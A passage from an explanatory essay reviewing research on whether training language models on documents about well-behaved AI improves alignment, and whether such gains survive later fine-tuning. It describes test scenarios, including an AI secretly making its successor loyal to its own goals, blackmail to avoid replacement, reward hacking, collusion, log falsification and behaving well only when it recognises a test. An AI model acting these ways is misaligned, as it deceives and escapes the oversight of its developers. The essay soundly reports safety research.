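The two rules are related. In *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) explain that Rescorla and Wagner's rule is essentially a version of the "delta rule", which engineers had published in 1960. Backpropagation, the method that trains modern neural networks, extends the delta rule to networks with more layers.

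There is some reason to expect both people and models to learn more from surprising examples. Kurdi and colleagues rely on this principle when they suggest that the 2001 quiz no longer surprises people, and they cite studies in which exemplars had less effect on people who already had more contact with the group. A model should learn most from a story about an AI accepting shutdown if it had predicted that the AI would refuse.

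But the simple rule leaves out a lot of human learning. It doesn't explain why a bare statement lowered IAT scores more than actual pairings did. It also includes nothing about the past except the current strength of each link, so it can't explain why an animal's extinguished response partly returns after a rest. If old human attitudes return in a similar way, the shared learning rule is no reason to expect the same of models.

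### Why new lessons erase old ones

Training a neural network on something new can make it forget what it learned before. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving 1, such as 3 + 1, and then on sums involving 2. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the old ones. People who learn two conflicting lists of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but McCloskey and Cohen found that a network trained on such lists forgot far more of it.

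This happens because different lessons change the same weights. In a toy network, the output is the sum of one weight for each cue present, where 1 means honest behaviour and 0 means cheating. The network has learned to be honest when handling email, with weights of 0.5 for "assistant" and 0.5 for "email". Later training rewards cheating on coding tasks, where the cues are "assistant" and "coding". The output on these tasks starts at 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and training splits the correction equally between the two weights, which become 0.25 and −0.25. The output on email is now 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, down from 1, although no email example rewarded cheating.

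*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes in general terms how training a language model on one example changes its answer to another prompt. The effect depends roughly on the size of the training step, the size of the error and how much the two prompts rely on the same weights. Because prompts share weights, a good lesson can spread to new situations, but a later lesson can also damage it.

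Mixing old examples with new ones, often called *replay*, reduces the damage. In the toy network, alternating between email and coding examples leads to weights of about 0.33 for "assistant", 0.67 for "email" and −0.33 for "coding", which produce the trained behaviour on both tasks.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so can add them without disrupting older knowledge. They demonstrated this disruption with a network that knew about birds and fish and had to learn about penguins, birds that swim and can't fly. Training on penguins alone damaged its knowledge of other animals. Mixing penguins with the earlier examples was slower but preserved that knowledge.

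This result is awkward for anyone hoping to change a stereotype, because the network learned about an exception while keeping its general representation of birds. Replay protects whatever a developer replays, including old stories about dangerous robots. To preserve the effect of good examples, the developer would need to mix them into later training.

### Text in a prompt and changes in the weights

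A story in a model's *prompt*, the text the model receives before answering, is the closest equivalent to a primed thought in a person. The story affects how the model computes its answer but doesn't change the weights, so it has no influence on a new conversation that doesn't include it. Training on the story changes the weights, which is more like a lasting change of attitude.

The division is much less clear in people, because reading a story may leave a memory as well as a passing thought. The racial-bias experiments, for example, couldn't distinguish a changed attitude from easier recall. With a model, a researcher can remove the story and ask again.

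Learning inside a prompt can still look like learning through training. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule to choices a language model made while receiving rewards in its prompt. Like human participants, the model adjusted more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Its weights stayed fixed, so the same equation can describe learning that works in very different ways.

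Only retraining changes a deployed model's weights, so time alone doesn't erase what the model has learned. After a year in storage, it would give the same probabilities for the same prompt. Users might still notice a change if the company altered the model's hidden instructions, added notes from earlier conversations to the prompt, or replaced the model.

### Imitating people who have motives

The training rule has no evident counterpart to reactance, concern for self-image or the feeling of having earned a lapse, because the error contains only probabilities. But a model that learns to predict human writing also learns how resentful or vain people talk and act, and it can imitate them.

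Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this kind of imitation explains much of how AI assistants behave. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional heroes and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2022 and 2023 that described language models as simulators of characters, and suggests testing it by checking how much of an assistant's behaviour researchers can predict from its base model.

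On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a careful Assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one, and that these Assistants would put an unrequested security flaw in a program 0.1%, 10% and 50% of the time, respectively. After the model is trained on one program with such a flaw, the probabilities become 6%, 60% and 34% by Bayes' rule. This could explain why models trained to write insecure code have said in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people.

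If the user asks for a flawed program, all three characters might supply it, so the example is weak evidence of which one is writing. Marks and colleagues report that adding such requests to the training prompts prevented the wider bad behaviour.

A story about a well-behaved AI would likewise make good conduct more likely for AI characters in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to children learning from role models. But a child can admire a role model, envy them or decide their success is out of reach, while a language model can learn what AI characters usually do without any of these reactions.

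The theory also suggests how something like reactance could appear in a model. If the model represents the Assistant as mistreated, it might write the Assistant as resentful, perhaps even willing to sabotage its developer. The resentment would depend on the character, so changing the character should change the reaction.

### How far does the character view go?

Some evidence from inside models suggests that post-training does not build some traits from scratch. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity associated with particular traits. Patterns found early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the same traits after post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find patterns inherited from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make inheritance look more common than it is.

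Post-training still matters a great deal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models trained on documents about a desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, these models scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training. This fits the idea that post-training draws out a character the model has already learned, though a base model may also score poorly on such a test despite having learned the values.

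A strict version of the theory treats all fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, as in the example of the flawed program. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. They cite an experiment in which small models seemed to gain new abilities from training on chess puzzles. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected how the model wrote the user's lines as well as the Assistant's.

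Critics object that the Assistant isn't just another role. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* compares it with a simulated John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy would keep encountering evidence against the role, such as programming tools and its own fluency in dozens of languages, but the same evidence would fit the role of an AI assistant. Training that involves acting and seeing the results should therefore favour accurate self-descriptions. This seems right about facts such as being an AI, but those facts don't determine whether the AI is honest or accepts being switched off.

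*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for current models but doubts that it will hold for much more capable ones. Pretraining text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI, and heavy reinforcement learning on maths and programming is unlike the way people grow up. The resulting character might extend today's good behaviour in ways that people would reject. A commenter replied that traits strengthened throughout training would probably persist as the model became more capable. Neither side has the evidence to settle this, because the models in question would differ greatly from any studied so far.

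In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models comes from personas, but that cheating to earn rewards may come partly from somewhere else. If so, good examples could improve the persona and still leave some of the cheating in place.

### Three predictions

How much of a change in a language model survives should depend on later training, not on how much time passes. To test this, researchers could train copies of a model on stories about well-behaved AI, then train some copies further on unrelated text and others, for the same amount, on examples that reward the opposite behaviour. The conflicting examples should erase more of the change, and mixing in the original stories should reduce the loss. If unrelated text erased just as much, conflict between the lessons would not explain the loss.

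Good behaviour should transfer better when the examples come from many settings. Training the toy network on email alone gives "assistant" and "email" equal weight, so honesty in a new setting is only 0.5. With ten settings, "assistant" is present every time and its weight rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. This parallels Gawronski and colleagues' finding that varied backgrounds kept people's first impressions from returning. Researchers could test this in language models by varying the number of settings while keeping the number of examples the same.

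A language model should not usually rebound, meaning that its bad behaviour should not return at a higher level than if it had never seen the good examples. The training rule stops correcting once the error is gone, although shared weights can cause side effects elsewhere. To test for a rebound, the model should be compared with a copy that skips the good examples but receives the same later training. One version of the examples could show an AI obeying resentfully under pressure, and another could show an AI that agrees with the reasons for its conduct. If only the resentful version led to a rebound, imitation of the resentful AI would be a likely cause. A rebound after both versions would need another explanation.

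## Does reading about well-behaved AI make a model behave better?

Language models may learn from text how AI characters usually act, and much of what people write about AI is alarming. Films show machines turning on their makers, and safety researchers describe in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that a model trained on such text learns to predict bad behaviour from AIs, and then behaves badly itself when it acts as one. (Researchers call an AI "misaligned" if it pursues aims its developers or users don't want.) Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, drew attention to the idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), but in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he says it is still "pretty hypothetical".

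An early experiment at Anthropic gave this idea some support. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) trained models on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as a habitual cheat that does whatever earns a high score, and the other described it as never cheating. Neither set contained examples of cheating. The largest model's rate of cheating on test tasks was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second set instead. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code. Some milder effects remained, such as a greater tendency to tell people what they want to hear about politics.

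*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, interprets these results as a reason not to worry. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. For example, Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. The group thinks stories about AI affect a model only if they are very prominent in its training and little later training counteracts them. A commenter objected that post-training can't cover every situation, and that in unfamiliar ones a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining data.

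AI Futures Project adds that if the hypothesis is true, an easy remedy would be to give the model a million stories about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues produced roughly 7.5 million such documents.

### Four models with different training text

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a keyword filter to remove text about AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which showed AI behaving badly for one version and behaving well for the other.

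One test question, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can give the successor the developers' official goals, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear. Or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own goals while deceiving the evaluators. The matching good document was a textbook chapter about an AI that faces this decision, chooses the first option and explains why.

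Small models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked each question in four wordings and with the answers in both orders. The table shows how often each version of the model chose the harmful option. The last four rows show additional versions that received the documents only late in training.

| Training text | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after |
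|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
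| Good examples in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, even though the model given them was also trained on all the usual alarming text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data didn't include these situations, whereas the good documents showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it.

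The improvement extended to the held-out questions, which had no matching documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on similar themes, such as deception and seeking power. A model could do well on both by learning to pick whichever option has the AI defer to humans.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. The rise from 45% to 51% is small, and it did not extend to the held-out questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, as would one that always picked the first option. The researchers trained each version only once, and their margins of error reflect differences between wordings of the questions, not between training runs, so the six-point gap could be random variation in training. The late additions are better evidence, because scores of 67% and 74% are well above chance and those models also did worse on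 the held-out questions.

### What post-training left

Post-training weakened the effect of the good examples but did not remove it. All the versions went through the same post-training, which included about 176,000 safety examples. The gap between the model with good examples throughout and the ordinary model narrowed from 36 points to 22. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% for the model with good examples and 34% for the ordinary model.

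It also made every version with good examples choose the harmful option more often. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two kinds of training. Their documents were about deception and seeking power, while most of the safety examples in post-training taught the model to handle toxic or dangerous requests.

The model that read bad examples from the start is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because after post-training it chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary model (27% against 35%). The researchers suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. That wouldn't explain why the models that read bad examples late in training stayed worse than the ordinary one. Each version was trained only once, so chance is also a possible explanation.

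### Early or late?

Before post-training, documents had more effect the later they appeared in training. After post-training, this pattern was less clear. Including good examples throughout training gave the best result (13%), adding them in a short final stage came close (15%), and adding them only in midtraining gave the worst (24%).

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing. The model that saw good examples throughout was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, and the other two on about 500 million. Examples also made up half of the text in the final stage but only 1% in midtraining. The results do support the conclusion that a developer can get much of the benefit by training an existing model on the documents, without paying for pretraining again.

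The good examples may have reduced the models' abilities somewhat. The average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 49% to 45% when the examples ran throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but the model that saw good examples throughout fell further on two tests, from 85% to 74% on school science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Bad examples throughout training also lowered the average, to 46%, so good conduct itself is probably not the cause. The cause might be the extra documents or ordinary variation between training runs.

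### Would stories about kind robots do?

Most of the documents in the main experiment read like short, dense articles. The researchers also tried stories more like those in the human studies. They added friendly AI characters to out-of-copyright fiction, so that Huckleberry Finn, for instance, travels with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. A second collection of 28,872 stories starred an invented kind of being that always acted on a list of good principles.

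Both collections did much worse than the targeted documents. Much of fiction is scenery, plot and other characters, and a loyal companion in a story rarely has to decide whether to deceive its developers. The targeted documents described the same situations as the test. Tice and colleagues say this similarity may be the main reason for the gap. They suggest a fairer comparison, in which stories about the invented being would cover the same situations as the articles.

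When the researchers told the model to act as the invented being, it chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary model did. They take this as a sign that good examples can shape characters other than an AI assistant. But the models in this comparison had also learned from filtered text, which by itself makes harmful choices less common.

Personality questionnaires also hint that the effect is narrow. Before post-training, the model trained on good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary model, but post-training removed most such differences. On broader traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, the models hardly differed before or after post-training.

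Two further tests measured how well the good examples protect a model from later changes. In the first, the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless material, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models then made harmful choices about as often as they had right after post-training. In an earlier public draft, Tice and colleagues had reported a smaller version of this test, in which the ordinary model went back to making harmful choices as often as it had before post-training, while the model with good examples improved. After the larger test, they withdrew that finding and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

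In a second, harsher test, the researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. All four main versions behaved worse in general, and good examples gave no consistent protection. The model trained on good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

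### OpenAI's test on a stronger model

The models in these experiments were too weak to carry out tasks on a computer, so researchers could not tell whether models that gave better answers would also act better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models from 2025.

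Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues made three versions of a model that had finished pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad ones, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect. The three versions ended up about equally capable.

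The tests formed three rings, each further from the documents than the last.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the version with good documents did best and the one with bad documents did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. But all three versions scored much higher than the smaller models had, and the differences between them were smaller, especially on the held-out questions.

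The researchers ran seven tests of how the models behaved in conversation. One checked whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another continued real ChatGPT conversations from points where a model was likely to deceive the user, and a third gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. On five of the seven tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. The version trained on good documents did better on the blackmail test but worse on a set of dilemmas about human well-being.

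**Tasks that require action.** Some tasks gave the model a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others were programming problems that nobody could solve honestly, so a model that passed must have cheated. The version with good documents did best on two tests, which involved colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking long documents. The three versions' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

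After training on either kind of document, the model behaved at least as well in conversation as the version trained on neither. This fits poorly with the idea that a model copies the AIs it reads about, because that idea predicts that bad examples do harm. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, scores on every conversation test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on.

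Any extra documents might have produced the improvement, since the version trained without AI documents received nothing in their place. A fourth version, trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, would have shown whether the improvement had anything to do with AI misconduct.

### Why did the two studies reach different conclusions?

Tice and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as OpenAI did on the one test they shared, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tice and colleagues recommend their method to developers, while OpenAI reports that good documents "did not meaningfully improve the alignment of our model".

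| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | Similar to o4-mini |
| Good documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Other text alongside | Yes | None |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Reasoning training, none about safety |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality questionnaires | Two-option questions, conversations and tasks |
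| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |

The kind of test probably explains much of the difference between the studies' results. In OpenAI's study, the same three versions differed on multiple-choice questions but not on tasks, so the documents had some effect, but it didn't extend to tasks. Tice and colleagues might have found the same if they had been able to run such tasks. The result resembles that of Mousa's football study in Iraq, where goodwill towards Muslim players did not clearly extend beyond football.

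Reasoning training may also have mattered. OpenAI reports that the harm from bad documents tended to disappear during this stage, even on tests similar to the documents. A model that reasons before it answers can also work out which option people would consider acceptable, whatever it would have chosen without reasoning. That would raise all the scores, so the documents could make less difference. Tice and colleagues used neither reasoning nor reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how much of the effect would remain after either.

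Model size alone is a poor explanation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found strong effects in a model with about 110 billion weights. The model's task was to assign crews to trading ships. One version was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair but costly charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. Both then trained on the same examples, in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice was no longer the cheapest, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. However, a few conflicting examples were enough to undo this effect.

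The same experiments suggest why OpenAI's documents may have had so little effect on conversations and tasks. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the later training examples covered only five. The large model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues removed documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules and put general descriptions in their place. Documents seem to be most effective when they contain worked examples of the behaviour being tested. Tice and colleagues' documents contained such examples for the multiple-choice questions, but nothing like an impossible programming task.

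The amount of text is harder to rule out. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, not far below the 500 million that had large effects when Tice and colleagues added them late. But a stronger model may need more, and OpenAI says its amount might have been too small. OpenAI also didn't try adding documents during pretraining, which gave Tice and colleagues their best result after post-training. It didn't test other kinds of documents either, such as explanations of the rules a model should follow.

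Another untested explanation, which OpenAI raises, is that the documents taught the models to recognise tests. Many of the documents describe AIs under observation or in staged situations. A model that has read hundreds of thousands of them may be quicker to suspect that a dilemma is artificial, and so behave well in the test but no differently in ordinary use. This could explain why good and bad documents both helped, since either kind would teach a model what such a test looks like. The two conversation tests with the largest gains, blackmail and the dilemmas about well-being, used invented situations, while the test built from real ChatGPT conversations showed no large gain. But other tests with invented situations showed no large gain either, so the pattern is only suggestive. Researchers could look for signs of suspicion in the models' written reasoning, or compare staged dilemmas with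 realistic ones that call for the same choice.

Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiments by Tice and colleagues, which now has Korbak as an adviser, reports that leading AI companies already use techniques of this kind. But it calls them "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through those companies' post-training. The group has stopped pretraining models from scratch and is testing midtraining on a 120-billion-weight model, followed by reinforcement learning on longer and more realistic tasks.

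## Does the change survive later training?

Developers usually keep training a model after it gives the answers they want, for example to teach it programming or a new language, and their customers may train it again on their own data. Tice and colleagues found that harmless extra training left their models' choices largely unchanged, but other researchers have found that later training can undo much of an improvement.

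### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals. Ordinary safety training hardly addresses this value, so the effect of later training is easier to interpret. They took a conversational model with 8 billion weights and trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that linked compassion for animals with helpful, honest and harmless AI systems. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

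Both copies were then trained on general conversations unrelated to animals. The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management, and another language model graded the answers.

| Later training on general conversations | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

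The 36-point lead for documents in the first row can't show that they are the better format, because the copy trained on documents learned from 27 times as much text about compassion. It learned from 5.12 million tokens, while the copy trained on conversations learned from 0.19 million, partly because training on conversations counted only the assistant's replies.

That lead shrank to six points after 2,500 samples and to half a point after 5,000, a difference that could be chance. It shrank because the copy trained on documents lost about 25 points while the other copy gained 11, even though the new conversations weren't about animals. Both scores may have been converging on the level that general conversations produce on their own. A third copy, trained only on those conversations, would show whether either treatment still had an effect.

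Brazilek and Tidmarsh write in their abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples, but in their list of contributions they write that the gains "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". These statements are compatible if they refer to different comparisons. The advantage that disappeared was over question-and-answer training. In another experiment, models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and they kept that lead after further training on conversations. This is evidence that some effect lasted, but not that the original 77% did.

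Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because their model could already hold conversations when it was trained on the documents. This can't be the whole explanation. They started another experiment from a base model, and fine-tuning on conversations still greatly reduced the model's compassion, though reinforcement learning did not.

### 164 examples out of 8,192

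General conversations neither support nor oppose kindness to animals, but Baines and colleagues studied later training that contradicts the documents. They used the dispatch task described earlier, which they set in an invented world so that models would have few relevant habits from pretraining.

A dispatcher can follow either of two motives, which the researchers call Charter and Coin. Under Charter, a crew qualifies for a run if it has enough skill, any speciality the run requires, and fewer than three runs that week. The dispatcher gives the run to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, using further rules to break ties and ignoring cost. Under Coin, the dispatcher gives the run to the cheapest crew.

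The researchers trained one copy of the 110-billion-weight model on Charter documents, one on Coin documents, and a control copy on unrelated text. They then taught all three to follow instructions and trained them on 8,192 example assignments. In the first version, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest in every example, so the examples fitted both motives. In the other versions, they replaced 164 examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflict and the dispatcher follows one of them.

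The test used new assignments in which the Charter's crew cost, on average, about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew. The table shows how often each copy followed the Charter.

| Documents | All examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

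Training on the 164 Coin examples lowered the Charter copy's result from 90% to 13%. The control fell too, but by less, so the documents' advantage shrank from 53 points to 8. Using about five times as many documents raised the 13% only to 17%. The Charter documents' effect was lost just as easily in models with 12 and 27 billion weights. The Coin documents' effect lasted better in the largest model than in the smaller ones, perhaps because the largest already tended to choose the cheapest crew.

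The 164 clear examples made up only 2% of the total, but no others showed what to do when the motives disagree, and all 164 favoured the same motive. Clear examples had just as strong an effect when they favoured the Charter. They raised the control copy, which had learned nothing about the Charter from documents, from 37% to 77%. In the 27-billion-weight model, 164 Charter examples without the documents had a larger effect than the documents without those examples (85% against 75%). A developer who can write down the right answer to even a few hard cases may gain as much from that as from a large collection of documents.

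In conversation, the Charter copy that had been trained on the Coin examples was almost indistinguishable from the one that hadn't. It recited the rules when the researchers asked how it would pick a crew, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making money. Interviews alone would have suggested that the training had lasted. But in the price tests, the original copy followed the Charter however expensive that became, while the other abandoned it more often as the cost rose.

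Documents gave more protection in another of the researchers' experiments, which repeated work by Li and colleagues. The researchers trained models on documents about their intended character, then on example conversations that showed it, and tested them in scenarios where they could misbehave seriously in their own interest. One 32-billion-parameter model did so 6% of the time when none of the examples opposed the documents. When 2% of the examples opposed them, the rate was 31%, compared with 65% for a copy that had skipped the documents. At 20%, the rate returned to the original model's 67%. A second model lost its improvement only when 80% of the examples opposed the documents.

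The documents' effect may have lasted better here because the remaining examples still showed the intended behaviour, whereas the remaining dispatch examples were neutral. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also trained most versions only once, so small differences between their models mean little.

### Rules that the examples leave out

Later training can also weaken a lesson without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents about its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on solutions that used only four of those rules. Before fine-tuning, the largest model applied four other rules in 75% of the problems designed to test them. After 1,024 examples, it did so in 50%. For a 31-billion-weight model, the rate fell from 60% to 24%. The models may have learned to write Python 4 programs that look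 like the examples, which left out the other rules.

In the dispatch task, documents helped with rules that the examples left out, but not reliably. The largest model gained 34 points, as described earlier, but the 27-billion-weight model gained only 11 (from 26% to 37%).

Worked examples in the documents mattered for the Charter as a whole, as they had for those rules. With the usual documents, the 12-billion-weight model followed the Charter 65% of the time when the motives disagreed, compared with 22% for its control. When the researchers replaced every document that worked through an assignment with a general description of the Charter, the figure was only 37%. This is discouraging because a main hope for such documents is that they will guide a model in situations nobody can demonstrate in advance.

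The effect was even weaker under reinforcement learning. The researchers needed a reasoning model to test this, so they used a shortcut called *grafting*. They trained a base model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added those changes to the finished assistant. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), grafted beliefs behave much like those from ordinary midtraining, but that comparison used only 200,000 instruction examples and no reinforcement learning.

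After supervised fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the grafted model followed the Charter 40% of the time and its control 20%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points, and both models usually picked the cheapest crew. When the grafted model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew. The graft's effect was modest to begin with, so the test can't show whether a stronger one would last. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found effects that lasted through reinforcement learning.

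### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for such losses. They propose that models have *elasticity*, a tendency to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining when trained further.

Their argument treats prediction as a form of compression. If a model gives the next word a probability of one half, a computer can store that word in one bit. A probability of one eighth takes three bits. A model that predicts a text well can therefore store it in little space. But every model has limited capacity, and Ji and colleagues argue that it will mostly serve the largest dataset. If developers add a small new dataset, the model's fit to each older one worsens in inverse proportion to its size, so that roughly:

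amount of pretraining text × loss of fit to it = amount of alignment text × loss of fit to it

If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, later training would worsen the model's fit to the alignment text about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

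The formula describes a model fitted to all the data together, but developers train on one dataset after another, which gives the latest data an advantage that the formula leaves out. The proof also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation. The amount of later training can't be the only factor either, since two copies of the dispatch model trained on the same number of examples and ended up at 90% and 13%.

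Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier copies' answers. The later copies had a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.1719 to 0.1721. They interpret this as resistance to alignment. But the later copies had also had more training on that kind of text, which might have made either set of answers easier for them to predict.

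In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models with more of the good training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first, especially in larger models and those with more pretraining, and then levelled off. By "rebound", they mean this quick return towards the starting point, not beyond it. Because the later examples taught the opposite behaviour, it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from a pull towards pretraining and how much from ordinary learning.

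Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same quick return in newer models, no matter how long the first round of training had lasted. They also trained models to misbehave, and these models went back to normal after a few steps of training on harmless answers. Models therefore don't seem to resist good behaviour in particular.

Huang and colleagues also varied the safe answers, from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. Models trained on the least varied answers lost their safety fastest, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. This is stronger evidence of fragility than a test with unsafe examples, because the later data didn't teach the models to misbehave. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the effect of variety.

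The lost training also continued to affect the models. The researchers trained models until their safety scores were back near the starting point, then repeated the original safety training. Models that had spent longer on it the first time relearned it faster. The same happened with misbehaviour, so a few bad examples may be enough to bring back misbehaviour that developers have apparently trained out of a model.

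### How can developers preserve a trained value?

The simplest protection is to replay earlier examples during later training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, researchers fine-tuned finished models on 60,000 chemistry samples, and the models' failure rate on a test of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2%.

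*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using old examples. The researchers taught a model programming, German summarisation and science question answering. Training it again on the safe answers in the old examples reduced its compliance with harmful requests. Training it to match the original model's predictions on those examples preserved the original behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was good. Too much training on safe answers can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

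Replay can preserve bad habits as well as good ones. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks learned rules of conduct from humans and then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Without replay, they ended up breaking the rules almost every time. With full replay, one type of network broke them at most 0.01% of the time. But when the task-only training came first, another type of network, also with full replay, still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of learning from humans.

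Another approach is to select which new examples to train on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on elasticity and treats the examples that would most change the weights as the most likely to undo safety training.

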